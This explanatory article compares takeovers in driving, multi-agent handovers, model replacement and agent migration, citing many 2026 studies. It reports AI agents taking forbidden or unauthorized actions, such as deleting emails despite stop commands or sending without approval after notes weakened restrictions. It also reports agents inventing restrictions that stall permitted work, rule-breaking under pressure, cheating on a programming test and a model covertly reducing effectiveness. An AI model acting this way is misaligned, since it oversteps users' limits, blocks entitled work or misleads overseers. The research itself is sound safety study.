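Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This would be true however well the operators drove, because crash reports leave out interventions that went smoothly. Three crashes would be alarming in 30 interventions but not in 30,000, and Tesla does not disclose the total number of interventions.

Even a crash rate would be hard to interpret, because vehicles pass control to humans mostly in hard situations. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 situations. The automation handles 99,000 easy ones and crashes in 10. It hands the 1,000 hard ones to remote drivers, who also crash in 10. The humans' crash rate is 1 percent, about a hundred times the automation's. But if the automation would have crashed in 50 of the hard situations, the humans prevented 40 crashes. Hospitals have the same difficulty when they compare surgeons,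 since the best surgeons often get the sickest patients.

Without remote driving, Tesla would often have had to leave the car where it was. Tesla told Markey that remote driving avoids waiting for an employee or first responder to come and move the car. A stopped car is unlikely to crash, but it may block an ambulance. It is therefore fair to compare the harm done by remote drivers with the harm done by waiting, including the risk when somebody eventually moves the car manually. In both Austin crashes an employee was already inside, so a third option may have been for that employee to drive.

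The federal data also do not cleanly separate crashes under human control from crashes under automated control. Espeland (2026), an NHTSA analyst, reviewed 1,493 crashes of highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025 in which the automated system had been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash would still count if a human had taken control 10 seconds before it. Espeland states that the figures are descriptive and are not safety claims.

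A company could learn more by testing its staff on recorded scenes where the right answer is known. Waymo already trains its workers on playbacks of real events and measures how often they answer correctly. If it published the error rate for questions like the one in Austin, outsiders could judge how far to trust a worker's "No".

### How long drivers need to take over

In a driving simulator, researchers can give every driver the same situation, which removes the bias toward hard cases. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game on a tablet. The car then issues a takeover request, perhaps because a crashed vehicle is blocking the lane. Researchers measure the takeover time, which is the time from the request to the participant's first deliberate braking or steering.

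Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time across conditions was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. People took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, or if the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as a light. They were also faster when the situation was more urgent, so a short takeover time may show only that the driver had to hurry.

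Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds made decisions sooner but generally drove worse, so a designer who compared the two warnings by takeover time alone would choose the worse one.

Drivers take their time resuming control when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people drive a simulated highway at 70 miles per hour and asked them to resume control with no hazard ahead. They typically took between 4 and 5 seconds if they had been watching the road and about 6 if they had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds. A warning timed for the average driver would leave the slowest without enough time, and a car cannot identify slow drivers in advance.

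Drivers also need time to start driving well after they put their hands on the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane after the automation switched off. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 280 feet in 2.7 seconds and more than three-quarters of a mile in 40. Drivers steered more steadily when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away. Handovers are easier when drivers expect them, but real hazards are rarely predictable.

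Participants in simulator studies know that they cannot be hurt and that they will probably be tested, and few have spent months getting used to a car that almost never needs them to take over. The measured times are therefore more useful for identifying what makes a takeover slower or faster than for predicting how long a tired commuter would need.

### What drivers say about handovers

Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers who had owned a car with driver assistance for at least six months. Twelve drove Teslas. The cars were at SAE Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time.

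Some drivers found handovers predictable. One said that her car gave back control only when it lacked the information it needed. Others were anxious. A driver in Washington State described a fast approach to a 90-degree turn on a back road, where the system would switch off if it could not see around the corner. Another driver's system switched off in heavy traffic on a six-lane highway. A third described the handover as, in effect, "nope, your turn" when construction had removed the lane markings.

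These drivers got control back where the road was hardest to interpret, and the same pattern distorts the crash counts for remote operators. The sample was sixteen volunteers, recruited largely online and at charging stations, so it cannot show how common any of this is, and the researchers did not time any handovers. One of the anxious drivers was also relying partly on what she had read about systems switching off just before a crash.

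Drivers in the interviews also described several accidental handovers, which takeover-time experiments are not designed to measure. Drivers had to keep some pressure on the steering wheel to prove that they were there, but flinching, gripping the wheel more firmly or barely touching the brake could switch the automation off. The Washington driver said that most of his handovers happened this way, often because he tapped the brake by reflex as he entered a corner. This left him in control in the middle of a bend, without having decided to take over and without a takeover request to prepare him.

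## What gets lost when one AI agent hands its work to another?

Many systems divide a job among several language-model agents, each working from the summary or plan that the previous one wrote. The agent taking over often has nothing else to go on, unlike a driver who suddenly gets control back and can at least look at the road.

A single agent can have the same problem. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job exceeds that limit, the software around the model has it summarize the work so far, discards most of the history, and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The same model may write and then read the summary, so the controller does not strictly change, but the model has no more access than a new agent would to anything the summary omits.

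### When an instruction disappears

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta AI, asked an agent to suggest emails she might archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, her large inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. *Incident 1542* in the AI Incident Database records her report that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

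Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a test inbox and ran it 100 times. The agent deleted nothing before the summary but deleted emails afterwards in 30 sessions, although no message had authorized it to. Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

The researchers then repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so the missing instruction was only part of the problem. In the session they use as an illustration, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. Repeating the instruction may not be enough to correct that kind of change.

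### Mentioned but no longer binding

A restriction can lose its binding force even though the next agent can still read it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in invented office tasks. In one, an agent has to send a redacted vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review first, and nobody has approved the summary.

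A first agent, the reviewer, reads the full record and correctly reports that the missing approval blocks sending. A second agent writes a handover note that describes the approval as "a formality" that "should not block the deadline". A third agent, the executor, works from the note and the task's goal, without access to the full policy or the approval records. It acknowledges that approval has not been granted but still requests sending.

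Sun and colleagues distinguish semantic availability, where the information is still in the note, from operational preservation, where it still limits what the next agent may do. They break a restriction into four parts. The stop status marks the action as blocked. The unmet condition is what has to happen first, here the security approval. The responsible authority is whoever can grant that approval. The permitted fallback is what the agent may do in the meantime, here request the approval.

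The main experiment had 1,296 runs on six model configurations. The reviewer had identified the restriction correctly in every run, and the underlying permissions never changed, so any weakening of the restriction happened in the note. In the control runs, the note included the whole restriction. In the other runs, the researchers had the note's writer handle the restriction in ways common in office work.

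| How the note treated the restriction | Runs | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full (controls) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to deal with | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it repeatedly | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
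| Cited a similar earlier case | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed format | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged more notes than deferring ownership did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. This may be because a compressed note mostly leaves things out, while a note that defers the approval can look like permission to go ahead. The study did not test this explanation.

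The percentages apply to notes written in these particular ways. They don't measure how often agents write such notes unprompted. The repeated compression was also partly simulated, because a single model response produced both the imagined chain of stages and the final note. The researchers ran a small check in two common multi-agent frameworks. All 16 repeatedly compressed notes lost the restriction's force there too, and 13 led to a forbidden action.

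Models differed widely. With GPT-5.4-mini, about 23 percent of notes weakened the restriction, but no run ended in a forbidden action. With one configuration of DS-V4-Pro, 65 percent of notes weakened the restriction and 58 percent of runs ended in a forbidden action.

### Why the stop label mattered most

Sun and colleagues next took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two executor setups, for 128 runs per comparison. With the unrepaired notes, executors recognized the restriction in 6.2 percent of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2 percent. After the researchers restored all four parts, recognition rose to 99.2 percent and forbidden actions fell to zero. The repair also replaced each note's recommended action with the permitted fallback, so the executors received better advice as well as fuller information.

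A separate comparison, with 64 runs for each repair, tested the parts one at a time.

| Part restored | Forbidden action |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Unmet condition only | 73.4% |
| Responsible authority only | 21.9% |
| Permitted fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop status only | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

Stating that approval was missing barely helped, while marking the action as blocked stopped every forbidden action. The stop label also mattered most when the researchers went back to the fixed set of notes and restored all but one part at a time. Executors recognized the restriction in 40.6 percent of runs without the label, versus over 90 percent when any other part was left out.

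The executor's instructions probably explain much of this. The researchers told it to treat the note as authoritative, to use a safe fallback if the note contained an explicit blocker, and to treat caveats as non-blocking. A stop label therefore triggered a rule the executor already had. An executor without that rule might respond less reliably to the label, or more reliably to the missing approval.

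A designer could adopt the same convention on purpose, but a stop label is a poor substitute for the whole restriction. An agent that inherits only "do not send" cannot tell when the restriction ends or whom to ask, so it may avoid the forbidden action and never finish the job.

### A safe action can hide a damaged note

The researchers also changed the executor's instructions while keeping the same 64 notes, 95.3 percent of which did not present the restriction as binding. A mild prompt to check for visible authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 percent. Stricter prompts, or a simulated permission lookup, cut them to zero.

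Light summarization gave a similar result without any added check. It weakened a quarter of the restrictions in 48 runs, but no executor took a forbidden action. A company that tested only the final action would have passed all of these systems except the one with the mild prompt, which would have nearly passed.

The damage would matter if another agent used the same note without making the check, or built a plan on it. Sun and colleagues did not pass the notes on to other agents, so this is only a plausible prediction. It is a good reason to test what a note conveys separately from what its first reader does.

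Scoring the notes is harder than scoring the actions. The researchers listed the forbidden actions in advance, but their score for a weakened restriction combined text matching with judgments from the model that wrote the note. Five other models rated 240 notes with no information about how each was produced. The majority rating matched the original score about 93 percent of the time on whether the restriction still governed action, but only 65 percent on whether the note identified the responsible authority. The overall finding that notes weakened restrictions is therefore more reliable than the figures on whether they identified the responsible authority.

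The tasks also limit what the experiment can show. Each offered a short list of actions under fixed permissions, whereas in a real office an approval might arrive halfway through the job. An agent that treated every inherited restriction as permanent would have done well in the experiment, even though it would do badly in such an office.

### What ordinary summaries drop

Summaries also lose restrictions even when nobody asks the writer to downplay them. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents from seven model families a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No agent broke the rule while the full history was available. After one round of summarizing, 30 percent of runs ended in a violation. In a sample of 81 summarized runs, there were no violations in the 18 where the summary kept the rule, while 40 percent of the 63 where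 it was lost ended in one.

Chen counted a rule as surviving only if the summary still preserved it, which is a stricter test than whether the summary mentioned the subject. The result is therefore compatible with Sun and colleagues' findings.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that read it. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summary, but in 53 percent when it worked from one by DeepSeek. There were only 15 runs per pairing, so the exact figures are rough. Still, they suggest that an operator can't judge a model's reliability after a handover by testing it alone. (An agent's behavior may also drift after its model is replaced even when the stored text is intact, which is a different problem.)

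Summarizing increased violations of company-specific rules the most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms such as not disclosing personal data. Models are often trained to refuse requests that violate general norms, so they refuse them whatever is in the summary. But an agent can follow a company-specific rule, such as sending status reports through a certain channel, only if the rule is in the text it receives.

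*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary kept 81 percent of the instructions. It dropped about 6 percent of those on what to build, but about 36 percent of those on how to work and 37 percent of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building by rereading its own files, but those files may not record a request to leave something alone.

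The losses also add up, because each new summary draws on the last. On a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one of the three on average, and the tenth omitted about two. The researchers did not measure how the losses affected the outcomes of the real sessions. On the programming test, cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules could not have started it. *MasDrift* (2026) describes the same asymmetry when agents delegate to each other, where the goal survives each handoff but the user's restriction weakens and then disappears.

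### Rules and permissions that nobody gave

A handover note can also contain a restriction or an approval that the record doesn't support. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for these in summaries by two small open-weight models. On new tasks, 1.2 percent of one model's summaries and 2.4 percent of the other's contained an unsupported restriction, while 0.1 and 1.3 percent contained an unsupported approval. The true rates are probably higher, because the model judges read only summaries that a rule-based program had flagged.

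In one case, a manager approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. The agent that continued from that summary renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with filler. Across 120 runs that began from summaries with false approvals, the same replacement reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7. Chu pooled those runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48.

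Invented restrictions were harder to remove. In the test Chu planned in advance, agents working from the original summaries asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs. Replacing the unsupported sentences lowered this only to 119, a difference that could easily be chance. Stating the true permission lowered it to 43. Many of these agents had earlier asked to act on the wrong target and been refused, so they may have needed to learn which target was allowed, and removing a false sentence would not give them that information.

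A clearer initial instruction prevented many of the errors. The agents' standing instructions had included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one stating that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. The share of summaries with unsupported restrictions then fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent on new tasks. Requests for necessary approvals hardly changed.

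Chu also cites an OpenAI report of a model in training that followed restrictions its predecessor had invented. So anyone who thinks a model should follow its predecessor's restrictions needs a way to tell the genuine ones from the invented ones.

### When a planner and a motion policy take turns

In robotics, the incoming controller may be unable to read a note. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose model, as the planner for a simulated two-armed robot. Under this form of traded control, the planner could move the robot itself or hand control to a motion policy, a smaller model trained on recordings of robot movements. The planner chose how long each handover lasted, up to 300 time steps, or 10 seconds of simulated time.

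Across 26 household, shop and factory tasks, the planner and a motion policy succeeded more often overall when they took turns than when either worked alone. The planner alone succeeded in 46.7 percent of attempts. The motion policies π0.5 and InternW0-Δ succeeded in 41.4 and 49.2 percent alone, and in 53.0 and 56.0 percent when combined with the planner.

In all 510 attempts with each policy, the planner began by handing control to the policy. The policy then carried out 92 to 97 percent of the first tenth of the attempt, after which the planner stepped in more often to test grips and correct mistakes. In successful attempts, the policy later regained control and carried out about 60 percent of the final tenth. In failed attempts, its share kept falling, to about 35 percent. Control changed about seven times on average in failed attempts and about four times in successful ones.

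Most failed attempts ran until time was up, which left more time for changes of control. Relative to the number of movement commands, failed attempts had slightly fewer changes than successful ones, so it doesn't follow that frequent handovers cause failure. The planner also tended to take over after something had gone wrong, such as a dropped object. It may have been in control at the end because the attempt was already in trouble, so this pattern doesn't mean the policy should get more control near the end. Similarly, remote drivers look worse than they are because cars pass them the hard situations.

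Comparing attempts at the same task removes some of this bias. The policy still controlled about 13 or 14 percentage points more of the movement in successful attempts than in failed ones, but two attempts at the same task can go wrong in very different ways. A better test would restart the simulation from the same moment many times and randomly choose which controller acts next.

The study gives more direct evidence of what was lost between controllers. At each handover, the planner supplied a time limit and wrote a reason, which often contained a subgoal. The software recorded the reason but did not send it to the policy, which worked from a fixed instruction for the whole task.

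In one attempt to fit a gear onto a board, the planner's reason for handing control to the policy was "Verify the released blue gear remains seated while withdrawing the hand". The policy never received this request and sent back no report on it. The planner then checked only an overview image and declared the task complete, although the gear lay unseated on the board. The subgoal was clear, but the software had no way to deliver it, whereas in the office tasks the note's wording had weakened the restriction.

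The commitment to keep holding an object could also be lost when the policy returned control to the planner. The planner received the width between the robot's fingers, which showed that the hand was holding something, but the planner's next command often moved one arm without also commanding the holding arm to stay closed. This happened 338 times after π0.5 had been in control and 316 times after InternW0-Δ. Within two further commands, the robot lost its grip or the planner reported a disruption in 17 and 19 percent of these cases, respectively. The figures were 6.5 and 9.9 percent when the planner left a holding arm without a command after its own movements.

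Some of that difference reflects which tasks involved more handovers. Within the same task, the odds of a disruption were about three times as high after π0.5 had been in control, but only 1.3 times as high after InternW0-Δ. Yao and colleagues propose motion policies that accept a subgoal, report whether they achieved it, and leave any held object in a stable grip. The current policies learned from complete tasks, so they would need training on subgoals that begin partway through, and a better message format alone would not be enough.

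## Is it still the same agent after its model is replaced?

An agent can change even when the next controller receives all of its stored text. In November 2026, Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing the model behind an agent and looking for drift, meaning change beyond the variation between runs of the same model.

Other researchers think an agent remains the same if an authorized chain of records connects the old version to the new one, no matter how differently the new one behaves. This view and the one based on behavior give different answers when an operator replaces a model or someone copies an agent.

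### Three models under pressure

Kang and colleagues took their test material from PACT, a set of workplace scenarios in which an AI assistant is pressured to break a rule. They used one scenario from each of 12 regulated domains, each in eight versions. The versions covered four conditions (no pressure, urgency, a manager's insistence, and an argument that the rule did not apply), each with and without an explicit order to comply.

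Each run had three turns. In the first, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. In the second, they gave it the scenario and a list of options. In the third, they challenged its choice and let it answer again. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the final choice complied with the rules.

The agents ran on three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All three received the same external state, which described a "compliance-aware enterprise assistant" and included three invented memories of resisting pressure, such as refusing a manager who wanted to skip a verification step. Each model ran with this state, with the same state in a fresh session, without it, and with an added paragraph about the change of model. Running every combination five times gave 5,760 runs.

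With the ordinary external state, GLM complied in 93.8 percent of runs, Gemma in 97.1 percent and DeepSeek in 94.5 percent. Running the same model a second time changed its rate by at most 0.8 percentage points.

| Models compared | Difference in compliance (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |

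By the study's test, an agent drifted when Gemma replaced GLM or DeepSeek, or when either of them replaced Gemma. Swaps between GLM and DeepSeek produced no measurable drift.

### What the agents promised

In the first turn, every agent in every run promised to comply. The judge rated the strength of each promise from 1 to 5 and never gave less than 4, even to agents with no external state. Asking a new model whether it would follow policy would not have helped an operator tell which model broke the rules more often.

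The question was easy, though, and every agent passed it. The study's "say-do gap" (the share of runs in which an agent promised to comply and then did not) is therefore the same as the violation rate, which was 6.2 percent for GLM, 2.9 percent for Gemma and 5.5 percent for DeepSeek. Kang and colleagues suggest that a more specific question, such as asking the agent to recall the relevant policy, might distinguish the models, but they did not try one.

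### What the external state did

The external state raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points (interval 3.3 to 8.7). It made no clear difference to DeepSeek (1.2 points, −2.1 to 4.8) or GLM (−0.2 points, −2.9 to 2.3). Gemma was the least compliant of the three models without the external state and the most compliant with it. The effect on Gemma was largest, at 10 points, when someone argued that the rule did not apply. That may be because the invented memories were about resisting similar arguments, but the subgroups were small.

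Without the agent's state (its stored text), Gemma's compliance rate was 2.6 points below that of the GLM agent it would replace, and with the state it was 3.3 points above. The state made Gemma more compliant but no closer to the GLM agent. Kang and colleagues say that the state "dominates" when an agent moves to Gemma, because Gemma's rate with the state was closer to the GLM agent's than to its own rate without it, but that is a generous reading.

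The added paragraph told the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not, and that it should "re-anchor" itself if it noticed any drift. Adding this paragraph had no clear effect on any model.

### How strong is the evidence?

The differences between models are small, and one interval barely excludes zero. The intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons, which make it more likely that a chance result will look real. A standard correction for the three pairs would widen each interval by about a fifth. By a rough calculation, the GLM–Gemma interval would then only just exclude zero, and the Gemma–DeepSeek interval would include it. The external state's effect on Gemma is much better supported, and its interval would exclude zero even after correcting for all of the roughly two dozen comparisons in the study.

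The researchers excluded 80 runs, 60 of them GLM's, because the judge could not classify the final answer. Counting GLM's unclear answers as violations would lower its rate by about 2.5 to 4 points, which is as large as the differences between models. The 5,760 runs also came from only 12 scenarios, so they cover few distinct situations.

The GLM–DeepSeek result also does not show that the two models behave alike. Its interval extends to 3.5 points, so the true difference could be as large as the one between GLM and Gemma. An average can also hide changes in individual decisions. A customer would hardly notice the swap if GLM and DeepSeek broke the rules in the same situations, but if they broke them in entirely different situations, nearly 12 percent of decisions would change while the average moved by less than a point.

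*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, includes a measure that would catch this:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the kind of outcome that a version of the system chooses for a request x, such as answering, declining, referring it to a person or authorizing an action. D is the share of requests for which the two versions choose differently. A value above zero isn't necessarily a failure, because the new outcome may be better, but the operator can inspect the requests where the versions differ. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when the kind of outcome stays the same. It would also need Kang and colleagues' comparison with a repeat run.

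The study gives good evidence that the same external state can affect models differently, but only weak evidence about how much drift a given replacement causes. It tested no closed commercial models, and its multiple-choice format misses many of the ways an agent's behavior could change. An operator can still test a planned replacement without a general law of drift. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its supplier releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again. That seems proportionate for an agent that approves loans but excessive for one that recommends household products.

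The baseline for comparison should be the agent as it was just before the replacement. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that an agent keeps changing even when its model does not, because it keeps compressing its history, adding memories and revising facts. If the shop instead used tests from the day it launched Robin, its chat agent, it could blame the new model for changes that happened under the old one.

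### Do memories survive the upgrade?

Kang and colleagues wrote their agents' memories by hand, but in practice the old model often writes the notes that the new one inherits. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this case with two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They invented 48 histories with 160 questions each and used random codes as the answers, so a model could answer only from the memory.

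Each model compressed the histories into ordinary prose notes, and each then answered questions from both sets.

| Notes written by | Correct when Llama read them | Correct when Qwen read them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Qwen scored 13.3 points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher with Qwen's. These effects nearly cancel, so the researchers found no general loss after a swap in their planned test. A company that looked only at the average would miss the serious drop when Qwen takes over from Llama.

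Accuracy depended much more on which model wrote the notes than on which model read them. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept about 86 percent of the evidence needed for the answers, and Llama's kept about 65 percent. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80 percent of the notes' total shortfall to the writing stage. A partial attempt to rewrite the notes in the new reader's style recovered none of the shortfall. When an upgraded agent seems to have forgotten something, the old model may never have written it down, as happens with handover notes between agents.

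Memories stored in a fixed format transferred almost perfectly. Each fact filled a slot, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". Llama answered about 85 percent of questions correctly and Qwen about 99 percent, whichever model had filled the slots. But the researchers had designed the slots to fit the events in their invented histories. A shop's records might have a slot for refunds paid but none for a refund that Robin had only promised.

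Some agents search their old conversations instead of keeping notes. A separate program, the embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the agent retrieves the passages whose numbers best match the question. When Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model, converting every passage again raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but converting only half raised it by 5.0. Both versions of the model produced lists of 1,024 numbers, so the half-converted system ran without an error message.

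Without the original history, rewriting the inherited notes never brought the new model to 90 percent of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories. Llama reached it for none because it hit its output limit before finishing. This is a good reason to keep the original histories, although storing complete customer conversations creates privacy risks.

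All of these tests measured whether a model could retrieve a fact. A new model could correctly report what Robin promised a customer and still not act on it.

### When the model changes during a conversation

Some services replace the model for a single request. Anthropic built this into its Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026. Automated checks examine each request for risky subjects such as hacking techniques and virology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the service reruns a flagged request on a less capable Opus model within the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it.

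The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. After that, the checks may send it to Opus again if the flagged request is still in the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use Anthropic's API get no automatic switching unless they set it up.

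In June, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's wording at the time, quoted by Constellation Research. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, while hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the newer Opus 5.5 also hands some requests to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85 percent in testing.

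At first, Fable 5 handled requests about advanced AI development differently, answering them itself but with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected, and that within about a day of the launch the company apologized and said it would make the restriction visible. A label naming the model would not have revealed the restriction, because the model had not changed.

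OpenAI uses a milder form of model replacement in Codex, its programming assistant. When a request needs extra safety checks, OpenAI lets the user retry with a faster model that may be less capable. The evidence that OpenAI also switches models without notice is weaker. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quotes OpenAI as saying it planned to add notices for people it was already rerouting to another model.

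A stand-in model has to continue a conversation that another model began. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this switch with nine models and two tasks, using 200 conversations for each task. One model wrote all the assistant's replies except the last, and another wrote the last. The researchers compared the result with a conversation in which the second model wrote every reply.

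In the first task, the user added instructions over three turns. GPT-5-nano's success rate was 13 points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5's was about 8 points lower when GPT-5-nano had written them. Of the 72 possible switches, 18 made a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about four. The success measure counted instructions from every turn, so some of the effect reflects the first model's performance rather than how well the second model took over.

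In the second task, models answered questions about a passage that stayed in view, and 16 of the 72 switches made a significant difference. The researchers think the new model sometimes stayed consistent with its predecessor's answers when it should have checked the passage again. If so, an agent can sound like the same agent because it is repeating its predecessor's mistake. The researchers recommend replaying old conversations through a new model before putting it into service. They did not test a switch from Fable to Opus, so their figures don't show how well Anthropic's arrangement works.

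### Sameness as authorized lineage

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines an agent by its persistent identity, memory and software body rather than by its model. The identity is a record of the agent's name, relationships and values. The memory includes unfinished work. The body is the agent's code, prompts, tools, policies and tests. The model is replaceable, and so are the machine, the chat accounts and the harness, which is the software that passes text to the model and runs its tools.

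The persistent parts may change. Memory grows, programmers revise the body, and an authorized person may update the identity. But each version must descend from the one before through recorded and authorized steps. Zhao and Zhao set six conditions, which they call invariants, for a valid migration to a new model or machine.

| Invariant | What it requires | What it would mean for Robin |
|---|---|---|
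| Identity and lineage | The identity record keeps its version and its traceable history | Robin keeps its name, its role and the record of who set them |
| Memory | The new memory continues the old one, with no silent reset | The note about the cracked kettle is still there |
| Body | The software version stays the same unless someone separately approves a change | The refund tool works as it did yesterday |
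| Authority | At most one cooperating copy may act for the agent | Only one Robin can issue refunds |
| Capability | Any gain or loss of abilities is visible | The shop knows if Robin can no longer send email |
| Self-description | Names of models, machines or accounts do not replace the agent's own | Robin does not introduce itself as model B |

The migration itself has six steps.

1. The operator stops giving the agent new work, finishes or cancels the work in progress, and raises the authority epoch, a counter that marks who is entitled to act.
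2. The software saves a checkpoint containing the identity, the memory, the version of the body and any unfinished tasks.
3. It verifies that the checkpoint is intact and that the new setup has the required abilities, before changing anything there.
4. It connects the agent to the new model, machine, accounts and passwords.
5. It loads the identity, body and memory, and opens a fresh session with the model.
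6. It runs final checks, takes up a new authority epoch, finds out whether any earlier action is still in doubt, and resumes the same tasks.

The authority epoch prevents an old copy from acting after its replacement has taken over. Suppose Robin runs on an old server under epoch 7. The shop begins a migration, raises the epoch to 8, and starts Robin on a new server under epoch 9. A day later the old server recovers from a fault and tries to issue a refund under epoch 7. The payment software rejects the request because its epoch is out of date. When an agent moves between machines, the checkpoint includes a minimum epoch, and the new machine must choose an epoch above both that minimum and any it has used before.

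This works only where software checks the number. Zhao and Zhao note that outside services such as Slack and Telegram don't check it, so a stray copy with a valid password could keep sending messages until somebody canceled the password. The two machines also share no lock, so if a migration fails, a person has to confirm that no new copy is running before restarting the old one.

### What the migration tests showed

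Zhao and Zhao built the design into an open-source program called Enoch. In one trial, they moved an established agent from a laptop to a desktop computer and back. They then replaced its model and harness, switching from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and changed its chat service from Slack to Telegram. The agent kept its identity, memory, software version and the numbers of 22 past tasks. In another trial, an agent began a two-stage calculation on a laptop and finished it on a desktop.

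They also ran five round trips from Codex to another AI system, Muse, and back, along with five matched runs that stayed in place. All ten succeeded on the first attempt, and none of the exported copies would start again. In a separate run, they killed the program waiting for Muse's reply. A new attempt completed the task from the saved checkpoint, and the software rejected a reply addressed to the earlier attempt.

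The tasks were simple arithmetic, and a human operator passed requests to Muse by hand. Zhao and Zhao did not test a crash in the middle of an outside action such as a payment, where a duplicate would do the most harm. They state that the results do not establish that the agent behaves the same before and after a move. They add that an authorized successor may act differently and that an unauthorized copy may answer every question about its identity correctly.

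### Identity as a contract about conduct

Zhao and Zhao (2026) built a separate benchmark, described in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, for what their migration tests leave out. They treat identity as a written contract that lists an agent's name, lineage, mission, values and working habits, along with rules about who may change them. They distinguish recall (stating one of these facts when asked), composition (combining several in a self-description) and enactment (acting on the values in a new situation).

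The enactment test used pairs of profiles with conflicting values and set the same decision for both. The right choice for one profile was wrong for the other, so an agent that always gave the same cautious answer could not succeed with both.

The researchers installed 16 invented profiles on three OpenAI models. Each profile named a "parent", an earlier agent that the current one descended from. The agents named the parent in all 48 cases when asked directly, but in only one when asked to describe who they were and where they came from. The wording of the request explains much of that gap. In a follow-up with eight profiles, the number of self-descriptions that included the agent's name, its parent and what it called its collaborator rose from none to seven when the prompt listed those three items.

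Scores for behavior ranged from about 56 to 83 percent across the three models and two sets of profiles. These scores depend heavily on the judge. When a second model regraded half the answers, the average overall score was 12.5 points lower. That drop is several times the size of the differences in Kang and colleagues' study. Their study also relied on one judge, but that judge had the simpler task of identifying which option an agent had chosen.

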